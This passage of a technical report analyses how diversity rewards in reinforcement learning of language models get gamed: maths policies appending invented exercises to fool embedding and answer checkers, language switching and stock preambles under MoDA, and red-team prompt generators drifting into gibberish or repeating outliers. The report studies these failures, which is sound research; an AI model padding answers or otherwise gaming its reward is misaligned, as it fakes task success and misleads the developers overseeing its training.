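The limit on answer length did not prevent this. Answers could be up to 256 tokens long, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedder in these experiments, processes up to 256 word pieces by default. The two units are similar in length, so most of the added text would have counted towards the embedding.

The reason the model added another exercise is unknown. In the text used to train mathematics models, one exercise often follows another, so the reference model may already have sometimes continued this way. Training could then have reinforced the behavior.

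Chen and colleagues next tried to discourage irrelevant text. They multiplied the diversity term by the cosine between the embeddings of the prompt and the answer, so that an answer less related to the prompt would get a lower reward. The model got around this too. In one example, it has to work out how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days. It correctly answers 5, then invents a problem about how long Bobby walks his dog and solves that as well, giving 14 minutes.

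In the rough model, the multiplier is weak even against text unrelated to the prompt. Adding unrelated text as long as the solution lowers the cosine with the prompt to 71% of its former value. This reduces the padded copy's diversity credit from 0.49 to 0.34, still above the 0.26 of a plain copy. The advantage disappears only when the added text is about twice as long as the solution.

Text that resembles the prompt avoids even this loss. The dog problem is the same kind of exercise as the original and has the same main character. It also repeats the prompt's closing instruction to think step by step and put the final answer after the marker, which probably raises the similarity further.

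The answer in the dog example contains two markers, one followed by 5 and the other by 14. If it was marked correct, as Chen and colleagues' account implies, the checker cannot have used the last number. A checker that did would have rejected the dog answer but still accepted the coin answer, which has only one marker in the published example.

A simpler remedy would be to cut off the text at the first marker before embedding it. The paper does not report trying this. Text after the marker could then not increase the reward. The policy could still put unrelated text before the marker, but interrupting its calculation might lead it to make more mistakes.

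### Scoring the whole answer

To prevent the padding, Chen and colleagues scored the quality of responses with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B. They write that padding does not occur with reward models, because these evaluate the entire response and not just the final answer. In the geometric picture, a padded answer now has a shorter arrow, so turning it away from the others gains less reward.

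The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives one example of each failure and no frequencies, so it is unclear how many answers contained unrelated text when the checker was used, or how carefully anyone looked for such text when the reward model was used. The test results show no large loss of accuracy. With the reward model, DQO solved 76.3% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 76.8% for training on quality alone. Within ten attempts it solved 91.2%, compared with 87.9%.

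Chen and colleagues list the need for a reward model as a limitation, because reasoning projects commonly check only the final answer. A learned quality score can also be high for a fluent but wrong solution, and comparing the solution with the known answer avoids this error.

### When the diversity term is too strong

A reward model can restrain the policy only while its score outweighs the diversity term. The paper shows this with Dolly, a collection of general instructions, where a reward model scored quality throughout. The experiment varied α and the identity matrix's weight, which is 1 by default.

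Lowering the identity weight strengthens the diversity term. In a group of four, the difference in ln det between answers with perpendicular embeddings and identical answers is 1.16 at an identity weight of 1, 2.20 at 0.5 and 5.88 at 0.1. The third column below shows this difference multiplied by α, which is the most a group can gain by spreading out. Distinct-1 is the number of different words in ten answers divided by the total number of words.

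| α | Identity weight | Largest gain from spreading out | Distinct-1 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 6.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 6.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.28 | 6.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.37 | 6.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.94 | 0.34 | 6.04 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.88 | 0.57 | 3.44 |

Up to a possible gain of about 2, quality hardly changes. In the last row the vocabulary is twice as varied as under the default and quality has roughly halved. (The paper's figures for the default setting disagree: quality is 6.56 here and 5.92 in the main results. The drop to 3.44 is far larger than this discrepancy.)

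The same change did less harm on GSM8K. With α = 2, lowering the identity weight from 1 to 0.1 reduced first-attempt accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%, but the share of problems solved within ten attempts fell only from 92.7% to 91.3%.

A low identity weight also raises the reward for slight differences. When the cosine similarity between two answers falls from 1 to 0.9, ln det rises by 0.06 at an identity weight of 1 and by 0.64 at a weight of 0.1. A small surface change, such as a reworded opening, would therefore earn about ten times as much at the lower weight. The paper does not show answers from the Dolly run that collapsed, so the drop in quality could reflect padding, nonsense or simply worse answers.

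### Which degenerate groups pay

The full counts from the city recommendations show how much depends on the formula that combines the distances.

| Training reward | Cities in 100 answers | Chance that two answers name different cities |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 6% |
| Quality and mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 63% |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 71% |

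The determinant's advantage looks smaller in the last column, which is calculated from the counts, than in the number of cities, because three cities account for 86 of the determinant's 100 answers.

In an invented example with four answers, mean distance favours two tight clusters, while ln det(L + I) favours four separate answers. If the answers form two pairs, with identical answers within each pair and perpendicular embeddings between pairs, the mean distance is 0.67 and ln det(L + I) is 2.20. If all four answers differ moderately, with a cosine of 0.4 between any two, the mean distance falls to 0.60 but ln det(L + I) rises to 2.57.

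This protects against repetition, but padding can also raise the determinant. If the policy follows each of four identical solutions with a different unrelated exercise of the same length, every answer's diversity credit rises from 0.22 to 0.56, out of a maximum of 0.69. The supply of unrelated exercises is also practically unlimited.

### Paying only for correct answers

Several methods use a quality gate that depends on the final answer instead of a separate reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes an agent that earned points for desirable behaviour without getting more answers right. At step 1,302 its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The guide's solution is to make those points depend on a correct answer.

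*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* tests such a gate directly. Its method, DIVER, trains on competition mathematics with groups of eight answers. DIVER does not use an embedding-distance reward. It measures diversity by differences in word sequences or by the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer. The paper compares giving the diversity bonus to correct answers, to all answers, to wrong answers only, and to all answers with a length penalty.

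When all answers or only wrong ones could earn the bonus, answers became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. The length penalty stopped the growth in length, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. The results are training curves without exact figures, but they support this restriction. They also suggest that long answers are a symptom, since a length penalty can suppress them without restoring good reasoning.

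As further safeguards, DIVER caps the diversity score at 0.65 and gradually lowers the bonus's weight, listed as 0.1, during training. The paper doesn't test either one separately, but we can use arithmetic to get some idea of what they can do.

The falling weight cannot discourage padding in a group where every answer is correct. All the answers have the same correctness reward, so their rewards differ only because of the bonus. GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, which cancels the weight and leaves the advantages the same. The weight matters only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This may be one reason DIVER's test scores changed little across the weights tested in the paper.

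The cap is more useful because all answers that score above 0.65 earn the same bonus, so padding an answer that is already that different doesn't raise its bonus. In a later analysis, DIVER's answers averaged 0.702 on the word-sequence measure, which suggests that many had reached the cap. Padding could still raise the bonus in groups of similar answers. An extra problem with its own equations would also raise the formula score, since those equations would appear in no other answer.

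The paper also offers a proof that the bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. The bonus rewards changes in diversity from one token to the next, which is a form of potential-based reward shaping. The result holds only if the final diversity score is zero or cancels out when an answer ends. In the paper's calculation, that score remains as the total bonus, so two equally correct answers can receive different bonuses. Protection against gaming therefore has to come from the gate and the cap.

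*ExTra* gives an embedding-distance reward only to correct answers. Each receives one minus its highest cosine similarity to the other correct answers in its group and up to six earlier ones. The method adds this bonus after GRPO has rescaled the correctness rewards, so the bonus's weight keeps its effect even when every answer is correct.

In training Qwen3-1.7B, the gated bonus alone raised average first-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1%, and success within 16 attempts from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions, reached 52.0% and 73.2% with a bonus weight of 1. With the weight of 5 mentioned earlier, the figures fell to 41.6% and 60.9%, lower than with no bonus. Too high a weight can therefore reduce accuracy even when the gate prevents wrong answers from earning anything.

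The coin problem is a counterexample to *ExTra*'s argument that its bonus does not encourage arbitrary behaviour because only correct answers receive it. The final answer to that problem was correct, so a gate that checked only the final answer would have given the full bonus. The same is true of the problem about Bobby's dog, if the checker took the first number. *ExTra* has no comparison without the gate and does not report looking for text after the answer, so its gains in accuracy do not show whether the policy also learned to pad its answers.

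*ExTra* may be partly protected, by accident, against unrelated text added after an answer. It allows answers of up to 4,096 tokens in training, but it also uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose default length limit would cut off the end of a long solution. The bonus would then depend only on the beginning, and the policy could still earn it by varying its opening sentences.

Measuring only the beginning of an answer can also make the measure less useful. When *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* calculated diversity on only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens, performance was lower than with complete answers, which were typically 1,600 to 1,800 tokens long. Cutting the text after the final answer would keep the whole solution, so it should reduce performance less.

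A stricter gate also checks the reasoning. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* trains a model to rewrite worked solutions as training data. A rule checks the final answer, and if it is correct, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judges whether the reasoning is consistent and sound. Only solutions that pass both checks can earn the embedding-diversity reward. With this hard gate, 74.96% of the rewrites passed the checks, compared with 71.58% with a softer version. Models later trained on the hard-gate rewrites averaged 21.12 on mathematics, compared with 19.52 for those trained on the soft-gate rewrites.

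Even this gate could accept a padded answer, because a sound solution followed by a second problem and its sound solution contains no faulty reasoning. The judge would also need instructions to reject irrelevant material. The paper acknowledges that nobody has compared the judge's decisions on reasoning with those of human annotators. A gate can also use a quality score for the whole answer, as *Forty Shades of Blue* does for open-ended questions, but whether it rejects padding then depends on how heavily the score penalises irrelevant text.

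### Whether padding is a surface change

Unlike a translation, an unrelated exercise adds new content to the text. The padded answer about Gretchen's coins also includes a question about powers of 5. But the prompt asks only about the coins, and the padded answer gives the same solution and total as the unpadded one. This report defines a surface change by the content that the task asks for, so the padding counts as one.

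This padding has a different cause from the language bias described earlier. That bias is an embedder error, since "navy" means the same thing in Korean and English but the embedder places the two words far apart. With padding, the embedder correctly separates a text about coins from a text about coins and powers of 5, because their meanings differ, so a more accurate embedder would not remove the reward for padding. The reward has to leave the irrelevant text out of the comparison or penalise it.

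Whether extra text counts as gaming the reward depends on what it is about. If the model had followed its answer with a second way to count Gretchen's coins, it would have added mathematical content that a diversity reward should encourage. A rule that cuts everything after the first final answer would remove that second method as well as the unrelated text about powers of 5.

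## Language switching and verbosity in open-ended answers

A request for a cocktail recipe or a metaphor about time has no single correct answer, so a reward for varied answers has to rely on a learned score to tell good answers from bad. *Forty Shades of Blue*, from September 2026, trains models of 8 and 9 billion parameters with such a reward. The paper identifies language switching and verbosity as ways to game the reward and adds a penalty for each. It gives enough detail about the reward to roughly estimate how strong the penalties are, but it doesn't report how often its models switched language.

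### Six roles and a gated reward

The method is called MoDA (Mode-conditioned Diversity Alignment). In training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different line in its instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The numbers have no meaning at first, and the model learns how to respond to each one. After training, users can include the role lines to get varied answers or leave them out to get a single good one. The training set consists of 8,000 general instructions and 2,000 open-ended questions.

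The reward for answer i is

reward(i) = 1 × quality(i) + 100 × gate(i) × distance(i) − length penalty − language penalty − format penalty

The distance is half the cosine distance to the nearest of the other five answers, measured with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Because the weight is 100, each unit of cosine distance adds 50 points.

Quality comes from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that scores the whole answer. Typical scores vary from prompt to prompt, so before training the starting model answers each prompt five times to provide reference scores. The gate then has its own threshold for each prompt:

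threshold = lowest reference score + α × (highest − mean)

The gate is 1 for an answer at or above the threshold and 0 for an answer below it. The quality term is

quality = μ × tanh [ (score − threshold) / (γ × (mean − lowest)) ]

with a tiny constant added to the mean's lead over the lowest score to prevent division by zero. The function tanh is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and +1, so quality can never add more than μ. The paper's settings include a "thresholding base reward" of 0.5, which is probably μ.

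As an invented example, suppose the reference answers score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5. The threshold is then 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. The gate rejects answers about as bad as the starting model's worst, but accepts answers somewhat below its average of 5. Above the threshold, quality has very little effect on the reward. If μ is 0.5, an extra cosine distance of 0.01 raises the reward as much as the difference between an answer that barely passes and an excellent one.

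The length penalty has a weight of 0.01 and applies to answers longer than 512 tokens. The language penalty has a weight of 0.1 and applies when the answer isn't in the same language as the prompt. A third penalty covers bad formatting and leaked role labels, such as "Role 3". It has no listed weight, and one version of the algorithm in the appendix omits it.

The paper reports a "severe language-mismatch issue" for GLM-4-9B, one of the three models, and a much higher language penalty for that model. The penalty's weight is 100 in the text but 10 in the table of settings.

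### How strong the penalties are

The paper doesn't give formulas for the penalties. The simplest assumption is that an answer in the wrong language loses the full weight once. In a variation on the earlier invented example, five answers say "navy" in English and a sixth says it in Korean. Each English answer has a cosine distance of 0.1 from its nearest neighbour and earns 5 points for distance. The Korean answer has a distance of 0.5 and earns 25. If all six pass the gate with equal quality, their rewards, excluding quality, are as follows.

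| Language penalty | Korean "navy" | Each English "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Qwen and Llama) | 24.9 | 5 |
| 10 (GLM, according to the table) | 15 | 5 |
| 100 (GLM, according to the text) | −75 | 5 |

A penalty of 0.1 offsets a cosine distance of only 0.002. If the assumption is right, the language penalty had almost no effect on the Qwen and Llama models, and only the gate could have stopped them from switching languages. The discrepancy for GLM also matters, because the Korean answer still gets the highest reward with a penalty of 10, but with a penalty of 100 switching can't increase the reward, since the largest possible distance reward is 100.

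The length penalty may be stronger. If it counts every token above 512, an answer at the limit of 2,048 tokens loses about 15 points, as much as a cosine distance of 0.31 adds. But nearly all the padding that can change an embedding fits within the 512 tokens allowed without a penalty, because of all-MiniLM-L6-v2's default length limit. The penalty can therefore discourage very long answers, but it has little effect on padding that increases the distance.

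The roles could also make a language switch more stable. Without roles, as calculated earlier, Korean answers lose their advantage as they become common. A model with six roles could give each role its own language, so every answer in the group would stay far from the rest. But in the paper, the answers of a model trained with a single role were nearly as far apart (0.239) as those of the six-role model (0.257), so the roles may not have contributed much.

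### Removing the gate

The paper trained Qwen3-8B with different versions of the reward to test its parts. The distances below are mean cosine distances (not halved) between ten answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Accuracy is the average over seven standard benchmarks.

| Training reward | Mean distance | Accuracy with roles | Accuracy without roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.145 | 56.6% | 62.9% |
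| Quality only | 0.131 | 61.8% | 63.2% |
| Distance only | 0.993 | 10.7% | 61.1% |
| Quality + 1 × distance | 0.204 | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| Quality + 10 × distance | 0.976 | 5.7% | 64.5% |
| Quality + 100 × distance | 0.970 | 5.4% | 61.6% |
| Full MoDA (weight 100, with gate) | 0.257 | 71.6% | 73.2% |

The last two rows use the same distance weight, but accuracy with roles is 5.4% without the gate and 71.6% with it. This is good evidence that the gate prevents a collapse, although it's unclear from the paper whether the penalties stayed on in the version without a gate. The weighted sums also show the sudden change that the exponential formula predicts, since the distance term has little effect at a weight of 1 but dominates at a weight of 10.

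A mean distance near 1 means that the embeddings of two answers to the same question are, on average, perpendicular. This is close to the maximum for ten answers, which is 10/9, or about 1.11, because ten vectors cannot all point in opposite directions from one another. Two good metaphors about time share a subject, so an embedder trained to detect subjects should place them well short of perpendicular. A mean distance of 0.993 suggests that the answers no longer share even the subject of the question, or that the embedder can no longer detect it.

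The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Four of the seven benchmarks use yes/no or four-option questions, so a model that guessed randomly on these and got everything else wrong would average about 18% overall. The models at 5.4%, 5.7% and 10.7% scored lower, so many of their answers can't have contained a choice that the scoring program recognised.

This result could come from answers in other languages, but also from gibberish, text on another subject, or answers that run into the length limit. The paper includes no answers from these runs, so the figures show that the models had stopped answering properly, but not which surface changes they used.

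In the ordinary mode, without the role lines, the same models still scored between 61% and 65%. The damage appeared only when the prompt included the role lines, so a developer who tested only the ordinary mode would have missed it.

Full MoDA can also produce very large distances. The main Qwen3-8B model reached 0.482, probably because it trained for four epochs (passes through the training data), while the models in this comparison trained for two. A version that writes out hidden reasoning before answering reached 0.909, even with the gate and the penalties.

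The quality figure beside that 0.909 is benchmark accuracy without roles, so it doesn't measure the quality of the answers that were so far apart. The quality score on NoveltyBench, a set of creative prompts, does measure the varied answers themselves. The reasoning version's mean distance there rose from 0.258 to 0.800, while its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Answers that pass the gate may therefore still be worse than the originals by another measure.

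### Evidence of language switching

The published training curves show total reward, diversity reward, quality reward and answer length, but not which language the answers are in. The printed examples from the trained model are all in English.

Some of these examples show real variety. When asked to name a well-received book, the starting model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, although four of the titles contain "night" or "midnight".

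Other examples show verbosity. Asked for a random chess move in reply to White's opening 1. b3, Role 3 assesses the position, lists five possible moves, simulates the roll of a die and only then names a move. Role 6 gives the same text word for word. These identical answers would both have earned a distance reward of zero in training, so one may be a copying error. The starting model also surrounds its move with commentary, though, and a few selected examples can't show how much more verbose the trained model became.

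The only evidence for language switching is therefore the note about GLM-4-9B and a statement that, in some cases, quality drops without the language penalty "due to reward hacking from language mixing". No number in the paper supports this, because none of the reported comparisons removes the language penalty.

The note about GLM doesn't make clear when the language switching began. GLM-4-9B's Chinese developer trained it mostly on Chinese and English text, and the starting model may already have answered some English prompts in Chinese. If it did, language switching would have been easy to discover and reinforce during training, and wrong-language answers in the trained model would not be enough to show that the distance reward caused them. A count of such answers from the starting model would help, but the paper doesn't include one.

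An earlier abstract of *Forty Shades of Blue*, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, credits the gate with preventing language switching and verbosity. But GLM needed a language penalty 100 or 1,000 times as high as the other models did, which counts against the claim that the gate was enough.

A quality gate can stop a language switch only if the quality model gives low scores to answers in the wrong language. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mending the Holes* that translation quality models often don't. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese. MetricX, which scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English rewording of the original. Training on such scores made the problem worse, and in some language pairs the trained models repeated the source sentence.

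MetricX is a translation scorer built for many languages, so the general-purpose reward model in MoDA may be stricter about language switching. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports no test of this. A developer could test it before training by translating a few hundred good answers and checking how many still pass the gate.

### Language mixing without a distance reward

Models also learn to switch languages under rewards unrelated to variety. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. Its developers rewarded it for correct answers and found that it mixed languages while working through a problem. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that the developers then added a reward for keeping to one language, which reduced the model's accuracy.

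Li and colleagues gave several models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and in English to find which stage of training causes the mixing. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no reinforcement learning on correctness, mixed languages on 8.8% of the Chinese problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model that was trained with it, mixed them on 77.4% of the Chinese problems but only 0.6% of the English ones.

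Li and colleagues also tracked a much smaller model as it was trained with GRPO to answer correctly. On English problems, the share of mixed-language answers rose from 25% at the start to 66% after 400 steps and 100% after 1,800. All the reported shares are multiples of 1/64, so the sample may have been as small as 64 answers. They attribute the rise to mixed-language answers earning higher rewards than single-language ones, which led GRPO to make them more likely. Mixed-language answers did score higher up to step 800, but at step 1,200 the single-language answers scored higher (0.611 against 0.555).

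A larger experiment shows how far a reward for correctness can shift a model's language. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on examples to reason in the language of the question. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding either correctness alone or correctness plus a small bonus for staying in that language. The table gives averages, calculated from their results, over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

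| Training | Reasoning steps in the question's language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 88.9% | 25.0% |
| Then a reward for correctness | 7.3% | 40.0% |
| Then a reward for correctness and language | 98.2% | 31.8% |

When rewarded only for correctness, the model went back to reasoning almost entirely in English. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports the same pattern for models trained on Chinese or German problems. After reinforcement learning, none of their reasoning stayed in the training language, while a model that learned from Chinese examples stayed in Chinese 99.7% of the time.

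In these experiments, models switch languages mostly in their reasoning, which MoDA removes before it computes the embeddings. But final answers can also switch languages. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether models answer in the language the prompt requests. Reasoning models did so less reliably as the problems got harder, while non-reasoning models stayed fairly stable. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered in the requested language less than 90% of the time for six of eight languages, even when the prompt let it reason in any language. Some of the language switching in MoDA's reasoning version might therefore have appeared without any distance reward.

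The pattern of language switching could help identify its cause. A reward for correctness tends to move all answers toward the language in which the model reasons best. A distance reward is higher when the answers in a group differ, so it should spread them over several languages. Counting the languages in each response group would therefore distinguish the two causes better than counting wrong-language answers.

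The proper test is four training runs, one for each combination of using or omitting the distance reward and the language penalty. *Forty Shades of Blue* already includes part of this test for Qwen3-8B. Its quality-only model had a mean distance of 0.131, about the same as before training. Answering the same prompt in several languages would probably have raised the distance, so the quality reward alone doesn't seem to make Qwen mix languages. It could still have switched all the answers to one other language.

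Running a language detector on the answers of the quality-only and distance-only Qwen models would largely show whether the distance reward causes language switching in Qwen. The paper reports no quality-only run for GLM, where the problem was severe.

### Needless preambles

The best-documented case of verbosity also concerns GLM-4-9B. After MoDA training, the model began its answers with unnecessary preambles such as "As a model...", and its NoveltyBench score fell from 4.14 to 2.739. Removing the preambles raised the score to 3.302. This recovers about 40% of the loss (0.56 of 1.40 points) and leaves the rest unexplained, although the paper describes it as recovering the performance.

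The paper attributes the verbosity to the quality model, which tends to favour long answers even when a prompt calls for a short one. This is plausible, since a stock phrase shared by all six answers would make their embeddings more alike and lower the distance reward. But if the roles use different preambles, the distance grows, especially for short answers. The paper quotes only one stock phrase and doesn't compare the preambles across roles.

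Even if the preference comes from the quality model, the gate can amplify it. If μ is 0.5, a preamble can gain at most about 1 point from the quality term alone. But if the preamble raises an answer above the threshold, the answer also receives the distance reward, which was worth 5 to 25 points in the "navy" example. A small bias toward long answers can then have a large effect on training. To separate the causes, one could remove the preambles from a set of answers and measure how much the quality scores and distances change.

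This case also qualifies Chen and colleagues' explanation that a smaller reward model from the same Skywork series stopped the padding of mathematics answers because it scored the whole answer. Scoring the whole answer is not enough to prevent padding if the score favours extra text. Such a model may penalise a second mathematics problem but not a wordy introduction.

The length penalty couldn't prevent the preambles, because a one-line answer is far below 512 tokens even with a preamble. The paper acknowledges that a uniform penalty doesn't suit prompts that need answers of different lengths, and suggests adapting the penalty to the prompt.

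### What explicit penalties can do

A penalty works only if it is large compared with the reward it has to offset. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a language reward of 0.1 raised the share of reasoning in the right language from 7.3% to 98.2%. MoDA's language penalty for Qwen is also 0.1, but it has to offset a distance term with a weight of 100, whereas the language reward had to offset a correctness reward of 1.

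A developer can avoid this tuning by making the language check part of the gate. Liu and colleagues do something similar for translation. They give the lowest reward, −25, to any answer that a detector finds is in the wrong language, whatever its other scores. In MoDA, a gate that also required the right language would remove the whole distance reward from an answer that switched languages, however heavily that reward was weighted. In the example, the Korean answer would then earn 0 for distance and each English answer would earn 5.

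A model can pass a language check while still mixing languages. *Think Natively* (2025) subtracts 1 from the reward unless a detector finds only the question's language in both the reasoning and the answer. It also rewards reasoning that agrees with an English solution. When Wang and colleagues reproduced this method, the model often reasoned in a mixture of Chinese, English and the required language, using just enough of the required language to pass the detector.

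A stricter test revealed the mixing of languages. When at least 80% of the reasoning steps had to be in the right language, 38.2% of the competing method's answers were both correct and consistent. When the requirement rose to 95%, only 22.9% were. The researchers' own method, which checks the language of each step, fell from 37.9% to 34.3%. A distance reward could create the same incentive to mix languages, because an English answer with some Korean phrases might pass a detector and still have a distant embedding. Liu and colleagues found that their detector alone struggled with mixed text, so they added a second tool to find the foreign segments. Detectors also have trouble classifying very short answers, such as the name of a colour.

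A language penalty can also punish good answers. If it requires the answer to match the language of the prompt, it penalises a French poem written for a user who asked in English, or a list of greetings in as many languages as possible. The check should therefore use the language or languages that the task calls for, which are easy to know in translation but have to be inferred from an open-ended prompt.

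Applying the penalty to the reasoning as well could reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues forced QwQ-32B-Preview to reason only in Chinese on the Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved its accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. In *x1* (2026), answers with more language mixing than before training showed slightly larger gains than answers with less, though the differences were below one percentage point. A penalty on the final answer alone lets the model mix languages while it reasons.

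Each explicit penalty blocks only the surface change it targets, and the distance reward still favors the others. MoDA's penalties cover length, language, formatting and role labels, but not changes of narrator or tone. A model can therefore still try answering in a pirate's voice, for example, even when switching to Korean no longer raises its reward.

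## Unreadable text and repeated outliers in red-team training

*Red teaming* means testing a model by looking for prompts that make it fail. Some developers train a second language model, the policy, to write these prompts, and a classifier scores the target model's responses. Developers add a novelty reward because the policy otherwise settles on a few prompts that work. The policy can then drift into text that barely reads as language, or find one unusual prompt and keep repeating it.

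### What keeps the text readable

Curiosity-driven red teaming, the 2024 method by Hong and colleagues, trains GPT-2, a small model with 137 million parameters. In its fullest version the reward for a prompt x is

reward(x) = response score + n-gram novelty + embedding novelty − gibberish probability − 0.001 × ln[π(x) / π_ref(x)] − 0.01 × ln π(x)

The n-gram term falls when x shares word sequences with earlier prompts, and the embedding term falls when x's embedding is similar to theirs. The printed formula for the embedding term sums the similarities to every earlier prompt, so the term would grow with the number of earlier prompts. But the paper also describes the term as lying between 0 and 1, so the code presumably averages the similarities, as Zhao and colleagues describe.

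The term with weight 0.001 is the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the prompts close to natural language but is weak. By the odds formula given earlier, a reward gain of 0.1 outweighs a probability under the reference model that is e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times lower. That gain is enough to offset about seven tokens that each have a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model.

The last term is an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for writing prompts that it currently finds unlikely. It is meant to stop the policy from settling on a few prompts, but it also works against the KL penalty. Repeating the earlier derivation with both terms gives the best policy as

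π(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(1/11) × exp(R(x) / 0.011)

where R(x) is the rest of the reward. The exponent is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01). If the reference model finds one text a million times less likely than another, the best policy finds it only 3.5 times less likely when R is equal. This is roughly like sampling the reference model at a temperature of 11, where 1 is normal and high values produce nonsense. Real training stops well short of this end point, but the formula shows how little these two terms do for readability.

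The gibberish penalty uses a public classifier that sorts text into noise (random letters), word salad, mild gibberish with grammatical errors, and clean text. The penalty is the probability that the prompt is gibberish, so it can reach 1. A readable prompt that repeats nothing already earns most of the available novelty reward, so writing nonsense should rarely add enough reward to offset the penalty. This may be why Hong and colleagues found the penalty easy to satisfy.

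They used the gibberish penalty only in the experiments where the policy writes instructions. In the experiments where the policy adds a few words to the opening of a film review, the KL penalty was the only term that favoured natural language. The paper's example prompts all come from the experiments with the gibberish penalty, so they don't show what the policy writes without it.

### What the ablations cover

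Hong and colleagues tested the other terms in the film-review experiments and reported the results as curves. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised the diversity of embeddings but not of word sequences. Adding the n-gram reward raised both. All three terms together gave the most diversity, and prompts succeeded at about the same rate. Raising the entropy weight from 0.01 to 1 made the prompts much less successful.

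A heavier KL penalty also increased diversity, but fewer prompts succeeded, because the policy stayed closer to a reference model that is bad at the task. Sampling at temperatures up to 2 helped less than the novelty rewards did.

One comparison shows that the effect of a diversity reward depends on which text it measures. An earlier method by Casper and colleagues rewards distance between the target model's responses rather than between the prompts. The policy trained this way kept writing similar prompts while the responses varied. Because the target samples its responses at random, a single prompt can produce many different responses, so the policy could probably earn the diversity reward without writing new prompts.

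Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report a run on instructions without a gibberish check. Zhao and colleagues, whose method is called DiveR-CT, compare two ways of using the same gibberish classifier. One adds its score to the reward. The other limits the average gibberish cost and enforces the limit with a weight that rises while the policy exceeds it and falls otherwise. The two did about equally well. The mean cosine distance between prompts was 0.391 with the limit and 0.385 with the score in the reward, a difference well within the error of either figure.

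The limit is also loose. As printed, the cost is minus the probability of clean text and the limit is 0.1, so no text could exceed it. The list of settings labels the cost "not_clean", which suggests that the code uses the probability that the text is *not* clean. If so, the average must stay below 10%, which allows one prompt in ten to be complete nonsense if the rest are clean. A policy already under the limit gains nothing by becoming more readable.

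### What the trained policies wrote

Zhao and colleagues' examples from the curiosity-driven method include long chains of words joined by hyphens, ordinary words run together, and invented words such as "crazyishheartedless". The examples from DiveR-CT mostly use real words and recognisable grammar, but some make little sense, such as a request to develop "a sarcastic venomous venom". These are selected examples, and Zhao and colleagues give no count of how often such text appeared.

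The n-gram reward is more likely than the embedding reward to have caused the odd words. If it splits text at spaces, it counts a chain of hyphenated words as one word that has never occurred before. An embedder splits an invented compound into familiar pieces, so the compound's embedding may be close to that of the same words written separately. Hong and colleagues already have runs trained with each novelty term alone, and counting the invented words in each would settle this.

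Comparing the text with a curated collection of test prompts gives a better measure of how natural it is. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much each method's word pairs overlap with those in the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the prompts | Overlap in word pairs |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.106 |
| DiveR-CT (three settings) | 0.023 to 0.031 |
| Curiosity-driven (three settings) | 0.011 to 0.019 |
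| Training without a novelty reward | 0.006 |

All the trained policies wrote prompts that shared few word pairs with the curated prompts. The overlap was lowest for the policy without a novelty reward, probably because it repeated a handful of prompts, which contain few word pairs. So the low overlap can't be attributed to novelty rewards in general, and a low score can mean either strange text or a narrow range of normal text.

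### Why an average over the archive rewards repetition

DiveR-CT compares a new prompt only with its k nearest neighbours in the archive, because the average distance to the whole archive barely changes when prompts repeat. DiveR-CT calculates the size of that change in an appendix.

Suppose the archive holds t prompts and a new prompt x has an average similarity s to them. The embedding reward is −s. The policy now writes x again. The archive has gained one item, whose similarity to the repeat is 1, so the new average is

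(t × s + 1) / (t + 1)

The reward has fallen by (1 − s) / (t + 1), which is 0.00009 when t = 10,000 and s = 0.1. For a near-copy, the appendix shows that the change lies between (ε − 2) / (t + 1) and ε / (t + 1), where ε is the small distance between the two versions. Both bounds approach zero as the archive grows.

Each repeat of the outlier lowers its reward only slightly, but the reductions add up. Repetition stops being worthwhile once an ordinary prompt would earn more. Suppose the 10,000 ordinary prompts have a similarity of 0.3 to each other and 0.1 to the outlier. After m copies of the outlier, another copy has an average similarity of (1,000 + m) / (10,000 + m) to the earlier prompts, and another ordinary prompt has (3,000 + 0.1m) / (10,000 + m). The two are equal at about m = 2,222, and beyond that the ordinary prompt earns the higher reward.

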